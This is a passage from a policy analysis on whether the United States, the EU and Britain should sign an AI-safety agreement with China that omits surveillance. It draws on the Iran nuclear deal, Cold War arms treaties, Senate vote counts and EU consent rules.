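The necessity argument holds only if q2 is much smaller than q1. If Beijing would accept an agreement with surveillance terms almost as readily as one without them, there is no reason to leave them out, even if legitimation does no harm. The argument also weakens quickly as R falls, so a supporter of a hotline has to show that it would legitimise almost nothing, which may well be true.

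L covers only the harm added by leaving surveillance out of the agreement, so fear of AI-enabled tyranny is not enough to justify a very large L. Suppose that a permanent AI-enabled dictatorship in China would be ten times as bad as the harm the agreement averts, giving it a value of 1,000. L would reach 80 only if signing an agreement that omits surveillance raised the chance of that dictatorship by eight percentage points. The surveys and Chinese media coverage give little reason to expect an effect anywhere near that size.

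The same reasoning limits S. An S of 500 would require terms that reduced the chance of dictatorship by 50 percentage points, and Beijing would almost certainly refuse terms that strong. A human rights sentence like the one in the cybercrime convention would be easier to obtain but would do much less good. Raising either S or q2 usually lowers the other.

A negotiator can also ask for surveillance terms first and, if Beijing refuses, settle for an agreement that omits them. If L is 20, seeking the agreement without surveillance terms from the start is worth 0.3 × 80 = 24. Asking first is worth 6 + (0.95 × 0.3 × 80), or about 29, provided that the refusal does no damage. If the request made Beijing suspicious enough to lower the chance of the fallback agreement below about 24 per cent, asking would do more harm than good. So the necessity argument may justify settling for an agreement without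 surveillance terms, but it does not show that negotiators should never ask for them.

Refusing any agreement has a value of zero here, so an agreement that omits surveillance is better than no agreement unless L exceeds 100. This is true even when holding out for surveillance terms would be better still.

### Who pays and whether they agreed

The calculation adds up harms and benefits regardless of who receives them. Everyone shares in R, including Uyghurs and Tibetans. L would fall mainly on people the Chinese state already watches, along with any dissidents it caught later. An L of 20 could represent a small loss for millions of people or years in prison for a few thousand. If harm to people already suffering repression counted four times as much, L would rise from 20 to 80, enough to cancel the silent agreement's advantage under the starting numbers.

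Those people have not agreed to the exchange. The Chinese government will not ask them, and foreign researchers could endanger them by asking. Wang's warning about voices missing from China's AI debate applies to both supporters and critics of an agreement. A campaigner who rejects an agreement on behalf of Uyghurs also decides for people who would face the pandemic it might have prevented. Lack of consent is a reason to reduce L as far as possible, but it doesn't settle whether to sign.

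Some critics may reply that certain wrongs should never be accepted, whatever the benefit. In his 2009 book *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises*, the philosopher Avishai Margalit argues that governments should almost always be willing to compromise, but must never make an agreement that establishes or maintains a regime of cruelty and humiliation. One of his examples is the compromise over slavery in the United States Constitution, which required free states to return people who had escaped.

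Margalit's rule would forbid an agreement that required democracies to hand over data on dissidents or supply Chinese police with surveillance technology, however large R was. The rule is much harder to apply to an agreement on pathogens that omits surveillance and requires neither of these things. Critics would have to show that the agreement helps maintain the surveillance. If some benefit to a repressive government's reputation were enough, the rule would also forbid vaccine aid, most trade and the arms treaties with the Soviet Union.

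### The 2015 Iran nuclear deal

The closest precedent is the agreement that Iran reached on 14 July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran accepted inspections and limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The agreement did not address how the government treated Iranians.

Critics of the nuclear deal with Iran made a charge much like the legitimation objection. An IBTimes UK article described executions and torture of Sunni prisoners and said most Western governments were "too keen to get a nuclear deal, at almost any price" to care. After the deal, Sight Magazine described a worrying lack of attention to human rights in the coverage. It also reported that Ahmed Shaheed, the UN's expert on human rights in Iran, had quickly urged President Hassan Rouhani to keep his promises on rights as well.

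The International Campaign for Human Rights in Iran interviewed 28 people inside the country shortly before the nuclear deal for its report *High Hopes, Tempered Expectations* (2015). The interviewees included lawyers, journalists, film-makers, former members of parliament and relatives of political prisoners.

| View | Share of the 28 |
|---|---|
| Support the negotiations | 100% |
| Expect failure to bring disaster, including more repression | 100% |
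| Expect a deal to help the economy | 71% |
| Expect a deal to improve the chances of political and cultural reform | 61% |
| Expect no improvement in political or cultural freedom | 36% |

The last group matters most here because its members, about ten people, expected the deal to do nothing for their freedom and supported it anyway. Their main reasons were the threat of war and the damage from sanctions. Several also thought the deal's failure would strengthen hardliners. One journalist and former political prisoner expected the security services to use continued sanctions as a reason to silence dissent.

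The survey is small, and the researchers chose prominent people, who may not have shared the views of ordinary Iranians. The researchers approached 44 people, but only 28 agreed to talk on the record. A year earlier, everyone they approached had taken part. It was also safer to support the talks, which were the government's main foreign policy, than to oppose them, although many of the 28 openly criticised Rouhani.

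Other evidence supports this. When negotiators announced the outline of a deal in April 2015, crowds in Tehran chanted "Our next agreement will be on our civil rights!", according to Global Voices' *How 8 Prominent Iranians Think a Nuclear Deal Will Impact Human Rights* (2015). After the final agreement, dozens of activists, lawyers and artists, many of whom had been in prison, recorded videos supporting it, Ynetnews reported. The International Campaign for Human Rights in Iran, which ran the survey, also welcomed the deal. In its *Nuclear Accord with Iran is a Victory for Diplomacy and Peace*, its director, Hadi Ghaemi, said that all sides had "correctly" made averting war the priority.

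The hoped-for political opening did not come. The leaders of the 2009 protest movement remained under house arrest. In April 2016 the Revolutionary Guards arrested Nazanin Zaghari-Ratcliffe, a British-Iranian charity worker. Security forces killed more than 20 people during protests around New Year 2018. Amnesty International's count of executions fell from at least 977 in 2015 to 507 in 2017 and 253 in 2018, but the 2018 drop followed a change in Iran's drug laws, so the nuclear deal probably contributed little to the decline.

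President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored sanctions. He did not need Congress to withdraw because the deal was a political commitment. His main complaints were that some nuclear limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups abroad. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo then published twelve demands for a new agreement, which included the release of detained American and allied citizens but not an end to Iran's repression of its own people. The omission of human rights therefore did not bring the deal down, but once critics of an AI agreement had other reasons to leave it, they could use its omissions against it, as Trump did with missiles and armed groups.

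Repression became worse after the withdrawal. Security forces killed at least 304 people during protests in November 2019, by Amnesty's early count, and executions rose to at least 972 in 2024. In October 2026 the International Campaign for Human Rights in Iran reported that 46 states had condemned Iran's growing use of the death penalty at the UN Human Rights Council. The government had its own reasons for repression, including fear of large protest movements, so the deal's collapse does not explain all of this. But the sequence is hard to reconcile with the idea that the deal legitimised repression and that ending the deal would reduce it.

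The years after the deal offer better support for the premise about leverage. The deal covered only nuclear sanctions, so the European Union kept its human rights sanctions on Iranian officials in force as a parallel track. But it added no names to the list between 2013 and April 2021, when it penalised eight officials over the killings of 2019. For much of that time, European governments were trying to save the nuclear deal and did not want to anger Iran's government.

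The war that the 28 Iranians feared came in June 2025, when Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. They had supported the deal because they could see the danger and because sanctions were making them poorer. An AI agreement would offer Uyghurs no economic relief, and the dangers it addressed would seem more remote, so nobody can infer Uyghurs' consent from the Iranians' support. Campaigners could ask Uyghur, Tibetan and Chinese exiles similar questions, including whether they would want an agreement on AI-made pathogens that did nothing about surveillance.

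## Whether the United States Congress would approve such an agreement

Critics in Congress can block an agreement with China only if it needs congressional approval, which depends on the legal form the president chooses. Two of the four forms available under American law require no vote in Congress.

### Four routes and the votes each needs

In American law, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present before the president can ratify it. A congressional-executive agreement binds the other country just as firmly, but Congress approves it as an ordinary law. That takes a majority in each house, and in practice 60 votes in the Senate, because a smaller majority usually cannot end debate. The president can make a sole executive agreement, which is also legally binding, under his own constitutional powers. The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow and the 1972 agreement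 on incidents at sea took this form, and an AI incident channel could too. The fourth form is a political commitment, which is not legally binding. Every AI understanding between Washington and Beijing so far has taken this form.

| Route | Approval needed | Effect on a later president |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of senators present, or 67 if all 100 vote | Binding until the United States formally withdraws |
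| Congressional-executive agreement | A majority of both houses, usually with 60 senators to end debate | Binding until withdrawal, and any law that carries it out stays in force until Congress repeals it |
| Sole executive agreement | The president alone | Legally binding, but easy to end |
| Political commitment | The president alone | No legal duty |

Even a treaty might not stop a later president from withdrawing. George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 2002 and Donald Trump from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 2019, both without a Senate vote. When senators challenged Jimmy Carter for ending a defence treaty with Taiwan, the Supreme Court declined in 1979 to decide the case. Congress can try to prevent such withdrawals by law. In 2023 it barred presidents from leaving NATO without its approval, and it could pass a similar law for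 an AI agreement.

The president isn't completely free to choose the form of an agreement. A 1961 law requires a treaty or an act of Congress for any agreement that would limit American armed forces or armaments in a militarily significant way. The law would probably cover a pact restricting military AI, but it would not cover an exchange of methods for testing whether models can help make pathogens. Congress can also give itself the right to review an agreement, as it did for the Iran nuclear deal.

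Congress is not close to voting on such an agreement, because the Senate can consent to a treaty only after a president submits it, and no president has submitted one. In a September 2026 speech at the United Nations, Trump rejected the idea of limiting AI development, which he considers crucial to American technological superiority, according to Enikos' *Politico* (2026), a Greek outlet's account of a Politico story.

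### Soviet and Russian arms treaties without human rights terms

The Senate has often considered security treaties with a government that jailed its critics. None of the four below contained human rights terms.

| Treaty | What it limited | Result in the Senate |
|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | Defences against long-range missiles | Approved 88–2 in August 1972 |
| SALT II | Long-range nuclear weapons | Signed in 1979, never put to a vote |
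| INF Treaty | Land-based missiles of shorter range | Approved 93–5 in May 1988 |
| New START | Long-range nuclear weapons | Approved 71–26 in December 2010 |

Repression played almost no part in the Senate's 1972 vote on the ABM Treaty. James Buckley, one of the two senators who opposed the treaty, objected to its promise to leave civilians undefended against missiles. The Soviet decree imposing the emigration fee is dated 3 August, the day of the vote, but news of it had not yet reached Washington. Senator Henry Jackson voted for the treaty but evidently did not think his vote had committed him to silence, since he spent the next two years fighting over emigration through a trade bill.

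SALT II is the one failure. The Foreign Relations Committee endorsed it by only 9 to 6, and critics objected to heavy Soviet missiles, weak verification and a Soviet brigade in Cuba. Carter asked the Senate to put the treaty aside in January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Human rights was not the reason it failed, and Moscow's hope of ratification had made it easier for Jews to emigrate.

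Ronald Reagan handled the INF Treaty differently from how Washington is now handling AI. His administration's agenda covered arms control, regional conflicts, bilateral matters and human rights. He would not make the treaty depend on human rights, but he and his secretary of state, George Shultz, repeatedly raised prisoners and would-be emigrants in meetings. In April 1987 Shultz attended a Passover meal in Moscow with Jews whom the authorities had forbidden to emigrate. In December, two days before Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the treaty, more than 200,000 people marched in Washington for Soviet Jews, and Reagan brought up the march with Gorbachev. The Senate approved the treaty on 27 May 1988. Three days later Reagan received about 100 dissidents and refused emigrants at the American ambassador's residence in Moscow, and on 1 June he and Gorbachev exchanged the documents that brought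 the treaty into force.

Senators in 1988 could therefore vote for a treaty without human rights terms, knowing that the president was himself pursuing the subject with the same Soviet leader. Senators voting on an AI agreement today would not have that assurance, because the White House accounts of the meetings with Xi hardly mention human rights.

During the New START debate, the pressure on Russia over repression came from legislators. In September 2010 Senator Ben Cardin and Representative James McGovern introduced the first versions of the Magnitsky Act. Cardin voted for New START three months later. Senator John McCain, who voted against the treaty, did raise repression in the debate over it. He asked how Russia would honour its obligations to the United States if it ignored those it owed to one of its own citizens, the imprisoned oil executive Mikhail Khodorkovsky. McCain saw the case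 as evidence that Moscow would cheat, and was not worried that the treaty would legitimize Khodorkovsky's imprisonment.

Human rights would most likely enter a debate on an AI agreement as a reason to doubt China's word. A senator who already doubts it can cite Xinjiang without claiming that the agreement legitimizes anything. These precedents have limits, though. The Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear warheads aimed at American cities, and the danger from AI is harder to show voters. The Senate has also become more partisan. Two-thirds of Republicans opposed New START, while no Democrats did.

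### The letters of September 2026

On 18 September, days before Xi's state visit, 29 House Democrats wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Scott Bessent asking for a sustained dialogue with China on AI. They wanted shared standards and red lines, a crisis channel, action against the spread of advanced AI to third parties, and contact between researchers, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026). The committee's Democrats published an excerpt in which the signatories cite pathogens and cyberattacks and acknowledge that there is "much we disagree on" with China, without saying what. Neither the excerpt nor the list of aims mentions surveillance or human rights.

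McGovern signed in the same month that he opposed Xi's visit on human rights grounds. He seems the member most likely to make surveillance a condition of AI talks, but his signature suggests he sees a state dinner and a crisis channel as different kinds of contact.

Five days later, 17 Democratic senators led by Chris Van Hollen asked Trump to seek a formal agreement. Their proposals went further than the House members'. According to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026), they asked him to consider a mutual pause in developing advanced AI and compared the task to nuclear negotiations with Moscow, which had produced ways to verify compliance. The passages in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* cover testing, "oversight and monitoring of models", human control of autonomous systems and verification.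 Neither those passages nor IANS's longer summary mentions state surveillance.

In discussing existing safeguards, which they called insufficient, the senators cited China's reported testing and registration requirements. Those requirements make developers test chatbots on core socialist values. The senators did not praise them and said they were unsure how consistently China applied them. But if 17 senators with expert staff can list political tests among AI safeguards, negotiators could also confuse the two meanings of "AI safety" in an agreement.

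Some members of both parties support talks. The Problem Solvers Caucus (2026), a bipartisan House group co-chaired by Democrat Tom Suozzi and Republican Brian Fitzpatrick, sent Trump a letter during the state visit calling for stronger coordination with China on testing and incident reporting. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, held a hearing on a possible agreement that week and said the United States "urgently" needed one on "basic inspections and safety standards", according to IANS's *US lawmakers urge Trump to press China on detained Americans, AI chips* (2026).

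### Legislators who take up both subjects

Ten senators also wrote to Trump asking him to press Xi to release detained pastors and members of religious minorities, including Uyghur Muslims. According to IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash* (2026), they were Republicans Chuck Grassley, Ted Budd, Roger Wicker, Katie Britt, Tim Scott, James Lankford and Ted Cruz, and Democrats Tim Kaine, Jeff Merkley and Peter Welch.

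At most three senators signed both letters. Seven of the ten who signed the letter about prisoners are Republicans, while every signatory of Van Hollen's letter is a Democrat. The other three, Kaine, Merkley and Welch, could be among the twelve of Van Hollen's 17 signatories whom IANS did not name. It named only Van Hollen, Maria Cantwell, Elizabeth Warren, Tammy Duckworth and Ben Ray Luján.

Other statements show more overlap. Kaine and Merkley were among ten Senate Foreign Relations Democrats who criticised Trump's May summit in Beijing but called dialogue with China important. According to Traders Union's *Senate Foreign Relations Democrats criticize Trump-Xi summit over Taiwan, trade and AI*, the ten thought talks on keeping advanced models from non-state actors could be useful, provided the talks did not weaken controls on American technology. Lankford backed AI talks in May and later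 signed the letter about prisoners.

| Legislator | On AI talks with China | On repression or surveillance in China |
|---|---|---|
| Lankford (R) | Supports them | Signed the letter on religious prisoners |
| Kaine (D) | Could be useful if technology controls stay | Signed the letter on religious prisoners |
| Merkley (D) | Could be useful if technology controls stay | Signed the letter, and sponsors a resolution on repression abroad |
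| Warren (D) | Wants a formal agreement | Cosponsors a bill to keep chips from China's surveillance system |
| McGovern (D, House) | Wants sustained dialogue | Opposed Xi's visit without progress on human rights |

All five are in effect already following a parallel track. None has said that an AI agreement must mention surveillance, but they may never have had to decide whether it must. A senator who favours talks can also still dislike the resulting text.

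Merkley's resolution condemns China's intimidation of critics beyond its borders, including in the United States. It had support from both parties and had passed committee, but Republican senators blocked it while Xi was in the country. This suggests that some Republicans will set aside a complaint about repression when pressing it would embarrass a president of their own party during a summit. They might also set aside such complaints if Trump signed an AI safety agreement with China.

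### What Republican critics object to

Senator Jim Banks of Indiana made the fullest Republican case against an ambitious agreement in a letter during the May summit, *Senator Banks Calls for Strong AI Oversight* (2026). He called the idea of a "grand bargain" naive, cited the Chinese Communist Party's "long history of deception", and argued that AI would be harder to monitor than nuclear weapons. He also insisted that the United States must be first to build AI systems that improve AI better than people can. The letter does not mention surveillance, Uyghurs or human rights.

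Two weeks earlier, however, Banks had introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act to keep American chips from "the military and surveillance apparatus of the Chinese Communist Party", according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Banks, Warren Introduce AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026). So he objects to the surveillance, but he raised it where American technology might contribute directly and left it out when he wrote about talks. That fits the evidence that material help matters more to repression than symbolic approval does, though Banks may have picked the argument that suited each document.

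Banks also proposed a test for cooperation with China. If a policy would serve American interests even if China cheated, it is worth asking China to do the same. Testing models for pathogen knowledge would pass, but a halt to training powerful models would not, because a country that stopped while its rival continued would lose its lead. A modest agreement that omits surveillance would therefore be acceptable, but an ambitious one would not. However, Banks was writing about talks and reciprocal steps, and might not vote for a treaty.

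Other Republicans have mostly talked about chips and the AI race. Steve Daines praised the September summit for bringing stability but said it was "very important that we continue to lead". In July, Tom Cotton urged the administration to counter American companies' growing use of Chinese models, according to IANS's *US senator warns against Chinese AI models* (2026). Cotton also has a bill that would put location trackers on advanced chips, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a similar one 42 to 0, Roll Call reported.

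A spy scandal has since hardened attitudes in Congress. In late October *The New York Times* reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was the target of a suspected Chinese intelligence operation. The Senate Banking Committee (2026) published a letter asking three parts of the administration to preserve their records on chip exports and the affair. The letter describes a Singapore company that had bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia's chips and whose executive may have passed information to China's main intelligence service. In a television interview taped on 3 December, four House Republicans, including Fitzpatrick, focused on the chips, espionage and the administration's failure to share information with Congress. Michael McCaul, one of the four, expected the affair to give export controls new momentum, according to ChinaTechNews (2026).

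An agreement that reached the Senate in this climate would meet strong resistance from people who think China steals and cheats. Most of them would oppose it even without the objection that it legitimizes repression. They might still raise that objection, because it could appeal to Democrats who are not moved by arguments about winning an AI race.

### Counting to 67

Stanton and Bickerton (2026) recorded in *Midterms map shows Senate before and after* that Republicans held 53 Senate seats and the Democratic caucus 47 before the November 2026 elections. Alaska's result on 17 November completed a swing to the Democrats. Hanson (2026) put them at 56 seats, including two independents, in *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*. Altimari and Lesniewski (2026) gave the same figure in *Mary Peltola unseats Republican Sen. Dan Sullivan in Alaska* for the Congress that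 meets in January 2027.

If all 100 senators vote, a treaty needs 67 votes. The whole Democratic caucus and 11 of the 44 Republicans would be enough. In the outgoing Senate, 20 Republicans would have been needed. Each Democrat who votes no raises the number of Republicans needed by one. Richard Blumenthal, who told Semafor that he doubted China was trustworthy, might be one of them. A congressional-executive agreement would need only four Republican senators to end debate, along with a majority in the House.

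Eleven of the 44 Republican senators is 25 per cent. New START won the votes of 13 of 42 Republicans in 2010, or 31 per cent, but nearly all of those 13 have since left the Senate. More recently, the Senate approved the Kigali Amendment, a climate agreement on refrigerant gases that China had already joined. The vote in September 2022 was 69 to 27, with 21 Republicans in favour. American manufacturers had lobbied for Kigali because it would help them sell new products. The technology industry is less likely to support an AI agreement. In September its trade groups were lobbying Congress against tighter chip rules, and limits on training models would cost some of their members far more than those rules.

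The seven Republicans who wrote about religious prisoners all won their seats in 2022 or 2024, so none was on the ballot this year. If all seven opposed an agreement that omitted surveillance, supporters would need 11 of the remaining 37 Republicans. That would be harder but still possible, and Lankford's support for talks makes it unlikely that the seven would vote together. If Kaine, Merkley and Welch joined all seven in opposition, supporters would need 14 of the 37.

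Ten senators who sincerely objected that a treaty would legitimize repression could make it much harder to approve, but they could not defeat it alone, because that takes 34 votes. The rest would have to come from senators worried about cheating or the AI race, and 44 Republicans would include plenty of those even if nobody raised this objection. It is most likely to defeat an agreement if the vote is close or if the objection gives Democrats a reason to vote no.

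Toughness on China does not predict opposition to an agreement very well. In May, 16 senators led by Chris Coons and Pete Ricketts backed a resolution on China that the news site NOTUS described as taking a "tough stance" (Coons, 2026). The 16 included Banks as well as Duckworth, who signed Van Hollen's request for an agreement in September.

Approval would depend heavily on who was president. In experiments published in 2019, Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks found that Americans give hawkish leaders more credit than dovish ones for making peace with an adversary. Reagan had that advantage in 1988, and Trump could probably bring 11 Republicans with him more easily than any Democrat could. But Trump rejects limits on AI. A Democratic president elected in 2028 might want the agreement but be unable to win the Republican votes it needs, and the Senate will have changed again by then.

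### Public opinion

Polls give senators only indirect guidance. In 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American technology think tank, found that 80 per cent of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs found the same year that 53 per cent favoured friendly cooperation and engagement with China, up from 40 per cent in 2024. These results suggest that a safety agreement with China could be popular, but neither poll asked about one, and support for "rules" often falls when pollsters name a rival who might break them.

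No published experiment appears to have tested whether omitting surveillance would reduce support for an agreement. The closest research is about war. Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks reported in 2020 that people in the United States and Britain were much less willing to attack a country that respected human rights than one that abused them. Voters do, then, consider how a foreign government treats its people when they judge security policy. An arms agreement differs from an attack, because people who think an abusive government is more dangerous may want more limits on it and so may support the agreement more strongly.

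Senators also pay the most attention to people who care enough about an issue to contact them. Uyghur, Tibetan, Hong Kong and religious freedom groups are small but persistent, and an AI agreement has no equally established constituency. In a two-thirds vote, a few well-organised groups in key states could matter more than a national majority.

### What the Senate could attach

The Senate consents to a treaty by passing a resolution of ratification, to which it can add its own terms. Each term needs only a simple majority, but the resolution itself needs two-thirds. The terms differ mainly in whether the other country has to accept them.

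| Addition | A possible version on surveillance | Must Beijing accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The Senate does not regard the agreement as approving AI surveillance | No |
| Understanding | "Effective measures" do not include monitoring political speech | No, though Washington would notify Beijing, which could object |
| Condition on the president | A yearly report on AI surveillance in China, and proof that no shared research helps it | No |
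| Reservation or amendment | Each party limits its own AI surveillance | Yes |

The Senate can pass such terms easily, as it did with the Kigali Amendment. Before the final vote, senators voted 96 to 0 for a proposal by Mike Lee and Dan Sullivan requiring the State Department to propose that China lose its status as a developing country under the agreement. This let Republicans support a climate agreement while opposing Beijing, and the United States still joined. The Senate also attached more than two dozen conditions, understandings and declarations to New START, and Russia still ratified it.

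A declaration on surveillance would probably pass just as easily. It would address the weaker form of the claim that silence about surveillance legitimizes repression. An understanding would do more to stop China from citing the agreement to defend a monitoring programme, especially if Chinese officials received it and did not reply. The yearly report would give campaigners a regular occasion to present evidence, somewhat like the conferences that followed the Helsinki Accords, though China would not have to attend. Yaqiu Wang and the Human Rights Foundation might well be satisfied with such a package.

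A statement in a Senate resolution would not satisfy critics who think that any agreement adds to Beijing's prestige, because it would not change how the signing looks. Critics who want to withhold the agreement until repression eases would accept only a condition that China had to meet, and Beijing would almost certainly refuse it.

Senators who dislike the agreement for other reasons could take advantage of that. Additions need only a simple majority, so the 44 Republicans and seven Democrats could attach a surveillance limit that China must accept. Some would vote for it hoping to wreck the larger deal, as happened with the Jackson–Vanik amendment. A Democrat who wanted both the agreement and better treatment of Uyghurs would have to save the treaty by voting against a human rights amendment, and then explain that vote to constituents.

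If Congress approved the agreement by ordinary law, the same bill could ban the sale of chips to Chinese police and require completion of the unfinished rules on foreign security agencies. These measures would give the critics something more useful than a declaration. Congress made similar bargains when it created the China commission and the Magnitsky sanctions. Supporters of chip controls such as Warren and Banks would have a reason to vote for the bill. Beijing has protested against several of the chip bills and might abandon the agreement, but it would not have to agree to any statement about its own conduct.

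Critics would have none of these options if the president made a political commitment, because the Senate would have no resolution to amend. They could ask for hearings or pass a nonbinding statement of disapproval. To stop the commitment, they would need to pass a new law, and if the president vetoed it, they would need two-thirds of both the Senate and the House to override the veto.

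## Whether European and British parliaments would approve such an agreement

An agreement between only the United States and China would need no approval in Europe. The European and British parliaments would have a role only if the European Union or the United Kingdom joined a wider agreement or made its own with Beijing. Critics would have a better chance of blocking it in the EU, because the European Parliament can veto many treaties, while the British Parliament can usually only delay them.

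### When the European Parliament has a vote

Since 2009 the EU has needed the European Parliament's consent for many international agreements, but only legally binding ones, according to the Parliament's research service (EPRS 2025). Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, reproduced in Lewik's *Consent of the European Parliament when negotiating international agreements*, lists the cases that need consent. These include agreements that have important budgetary implications, set up a specific institutional framework for cooperation, or cover fields where Parliament normally makes law together with the Council, which represents the member governments. Agreements that relate exclusively to foreign and security policy do not need Parliament's consent.

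Whether a catastrophic-risk agreement would need the European Parliament's consent depends on what it covers. Rules for testing AI models probably would, because they overlap with the EU's AI Act, which Parliament helped to write, whereas a promise to keep AI away from nuclear launch decisions is security policy and probably would not. Parliament would probably also get a vote on an agreement that created a permanent body with regular meetings, which is the kind that would add most to Beijing's standing.

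No national parliament had to ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention for the EU to join, because it was not a "mixed" agreement. Member states join mixed agreements alongside the EU, and each must ratify under its own constitution. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) argued that the convention overlapped so heavily with the AI Act that only the EU had the power to join. The European Parliament consented in March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions.

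An agreement with China might not follow the same route. The governments stated in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) that they would assess later AI agreements case by case and that national security remained each member state's sole responsibility. An agreement that imposed duties on armies or intelligence services would therefore probably be "mixed", meaning it would also go to national parliaments. These include the Dutch and Lithuanian parliaments, which both called China's treatment of the Uyghurs genocide in 2021.

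| Form of agreement | Who must approve it |
|---|---|
| EU political commitment | No parliament |
| EU agreement exclusively on foreign and security policy | The member governments, normally unanimously |
| EU agreement on model testing or similar rules | The governments, usually by a qualified majority, and the European Parliament |
| Mixed agreement | The EU, and each member state under its own constitution |
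| British treaty | The government, unless the House of Commons keeps objecting |
| British political commitment | The government alone |

The European Parliament rarely refuses consent to international agreements. Marine Bardou studied all 344 that required its consent between 2009 and April 2023, and Scipod's *Quiet Early Bird or Loud Late Riser* reports that the threat of a veto matters more than its use. Two of the best-known refusals concerned Europeans' privacy. In 2010 MEPs rejected an agreement that gave American investigators access to European bank data, and in 2012 they rejected an anti-counterfeiting treaty that critics feared would lead to monitoring of internet users. Both times they objected to something the agreement would do rather than to a subject it left out.

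Parliament has also withheld consent over abuses abroad. In December 2011 it postponed a textile agreement with Uzbekistan because the Uzbek government forced children to pick cotton. It consented five years later, after international monitors reported that child labour had largely ended. This case is a better precedent for critics than anything in the EU's dealings with China, though Uzbekistan was a much weaker partner and the agreement covered the product the children were picking.

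### The EU–China investment agreement

The EU and China agreed in principle on 30 December 2020 on the Comprehensive Agreement on Investment, which would have given European companies better access to the Chinese market. Less than two weeks earlier, the European Parliament had passed a resolution condemning forced labour in Xinjiang, and many critics thought the EU was rewarding Beijing. According to *The EU-China Comprehensive Agreement on Investment* (2021), published by the Brussels think tank CEPS, much of this criticism came before anyone outside the talks had seen the text.

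The text did address labour. *The Labor Provisions in the EU-China Comprehensive Agreement on Investment*, a January 2021 post on a trade law blog, quotes the section in full. China and the EU each undertook to:

- carry out the conventions of the International Labour Organization (ILO) that they had ratified;
- make "continued and sustained efforts" to ratify the two ILO conventions on forced labour, if they had not already done so;
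- refrain from weakening their labour laws to attract investment;
- answer complaints before a panel of independent experts.

If the panel found a violation, the two sides would only have had to consult about what to do, and the agreement allowed no trade sanctions. Still, the blog post described China's acceptance of outside scrutiny of its labour practices as surprising, and suggested that the panel's findings alone could embarrass China. Critics replied that a promise to make efforts had no deadline. The EU's chief negotiator, Maria Martin-Prat, defended the terms in the South China Morning Post's *EU-China investment treaty* but conceded that no treaty could end forced labour on its own. She said the EU was also considering measures that did not need China's agreement.

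Both sides later did some of what the agreement envisaged, although it has not come into force. China ratified the two forced labour conventions in August 2022. In 2024 the EU adopted a ban on goods made with forced labour, which applies from December 2027. Ratification has not satisfied those who document labour transfers in Xinjiang, and the European ban, unlike American law, does not presume that goods from the region are made with forced labour. Still, Beijing accepted a human rights obligation that European negotiators had asked for, which is evidence against the view that it never will. Forced labour is a much easier subject for Beijing than surveillance, because Chinese law already prohibits forced labour and the government denies using it.

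### How much the rights objection contributed to the freeze

On 22 March 2021 the EU imposed sanctions on four Chinese officials and a police body over abuses in Xinjiang. Beijing retaliated within minutes against ten people and four entities, including five MEPs and the European Parliament's human rights subcommittee. On 20 May Parliament voted by 599 to 30, with 58 abstentions, for a resolution stating that its consideration of the EU-China investment agreement had "justifiably" been frozen.

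The European Parliament's *Chinese countersanctions on EU entities and MEPs and MPs* (2021) states that MEPs would not consider the investment agreement until China lifted its sanctions. MEPs did not commit to approving it afterwards. They promised to take human rights in China into account in any later vote, and urged the Commission to use the agreement as leverage. In the preamble they called it unacceptable to handle trade and investment "outside the general context of human rights issues". An MEP who applied the same principle to AI could not accept handling AI safety and human rights on separate tracks.

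Some of the 599 votes must therefore have come from members who would have approved the agreement but wanted to defend their colleagues, so the total does not show how many members opposed it on human rights grounds. But the agreement was already in trouble before China's sanctions. In a January resolution on Hong Kong, Parliament had regretted that the Commission had not used the investment talks as leverage, and two months before the sanctions, the post on the agreement's labour provisions had called its prospects "shaky".

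China lifted its sanctions on MEPs and Parliament's committees in 2025, but this did not revive the EU-China investment agreement. That May, Marjut Hannonen, who headed trade at the EU's delegation in Beijing, complained of growing market barriers, Business Standard reported. In 2026 Sabine Weyand, the departing head of the Commission's trade department, called the deal "an agreement from another time and for another China". Bermingham adds in *China-EU investment deal should stay in ‘deep freezer’, outgoing trade chief warns* that Beijing had been suggesting a revival and that Weyand's main worry was Chinese "macroeconomic imbalances". Finland's foreign minister, Elina Valtonen, cited China's ties with Russia as a reason against any new deal.

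Human rights complaints put the EU-China investment agreement in doubt, Chinese sanctions stopped it, and economic disputes have kept it frozen since. The European Parliament never voted on whether the agreement's labour terms were good enough, so nobody can know how it would have voted.

The episode does expose a weakness in pursuing human rights separately, as defenders of an agreement that omits surveillance recommend. The EU did so through sanctions, and Beijing then punished the legislators whose consent it needed. Beijing could retaliate again if the EU sanctioned more Chinese officials over surveillance while an AI agreement was awaiting consent. Chinese leaders now know the consequences of retaliating, which may make them more careful.

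### How the British Parliament can delay a treaty

The British government negotiates and ratifies treaties itself. The *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010* gives Parliament only a chance to object:

1. A minister lays the treaty before Parliament with an explanation.
2. Each House has 21 sitting days in which to resolve that the government should not ratify it.
3. If only the House of Lords objects, the minister can state why the treaty should go ahead and then ratify it.
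4. If the House of Commons objects, the minister must give reasons and wait another 21 sitting days. The Commons can object again, and can in principle repeat this indefinitely.

In exceptional cases a minister can skip the procedure, unless either House has already objected. The act covers only agreements that bind Britain under international law.

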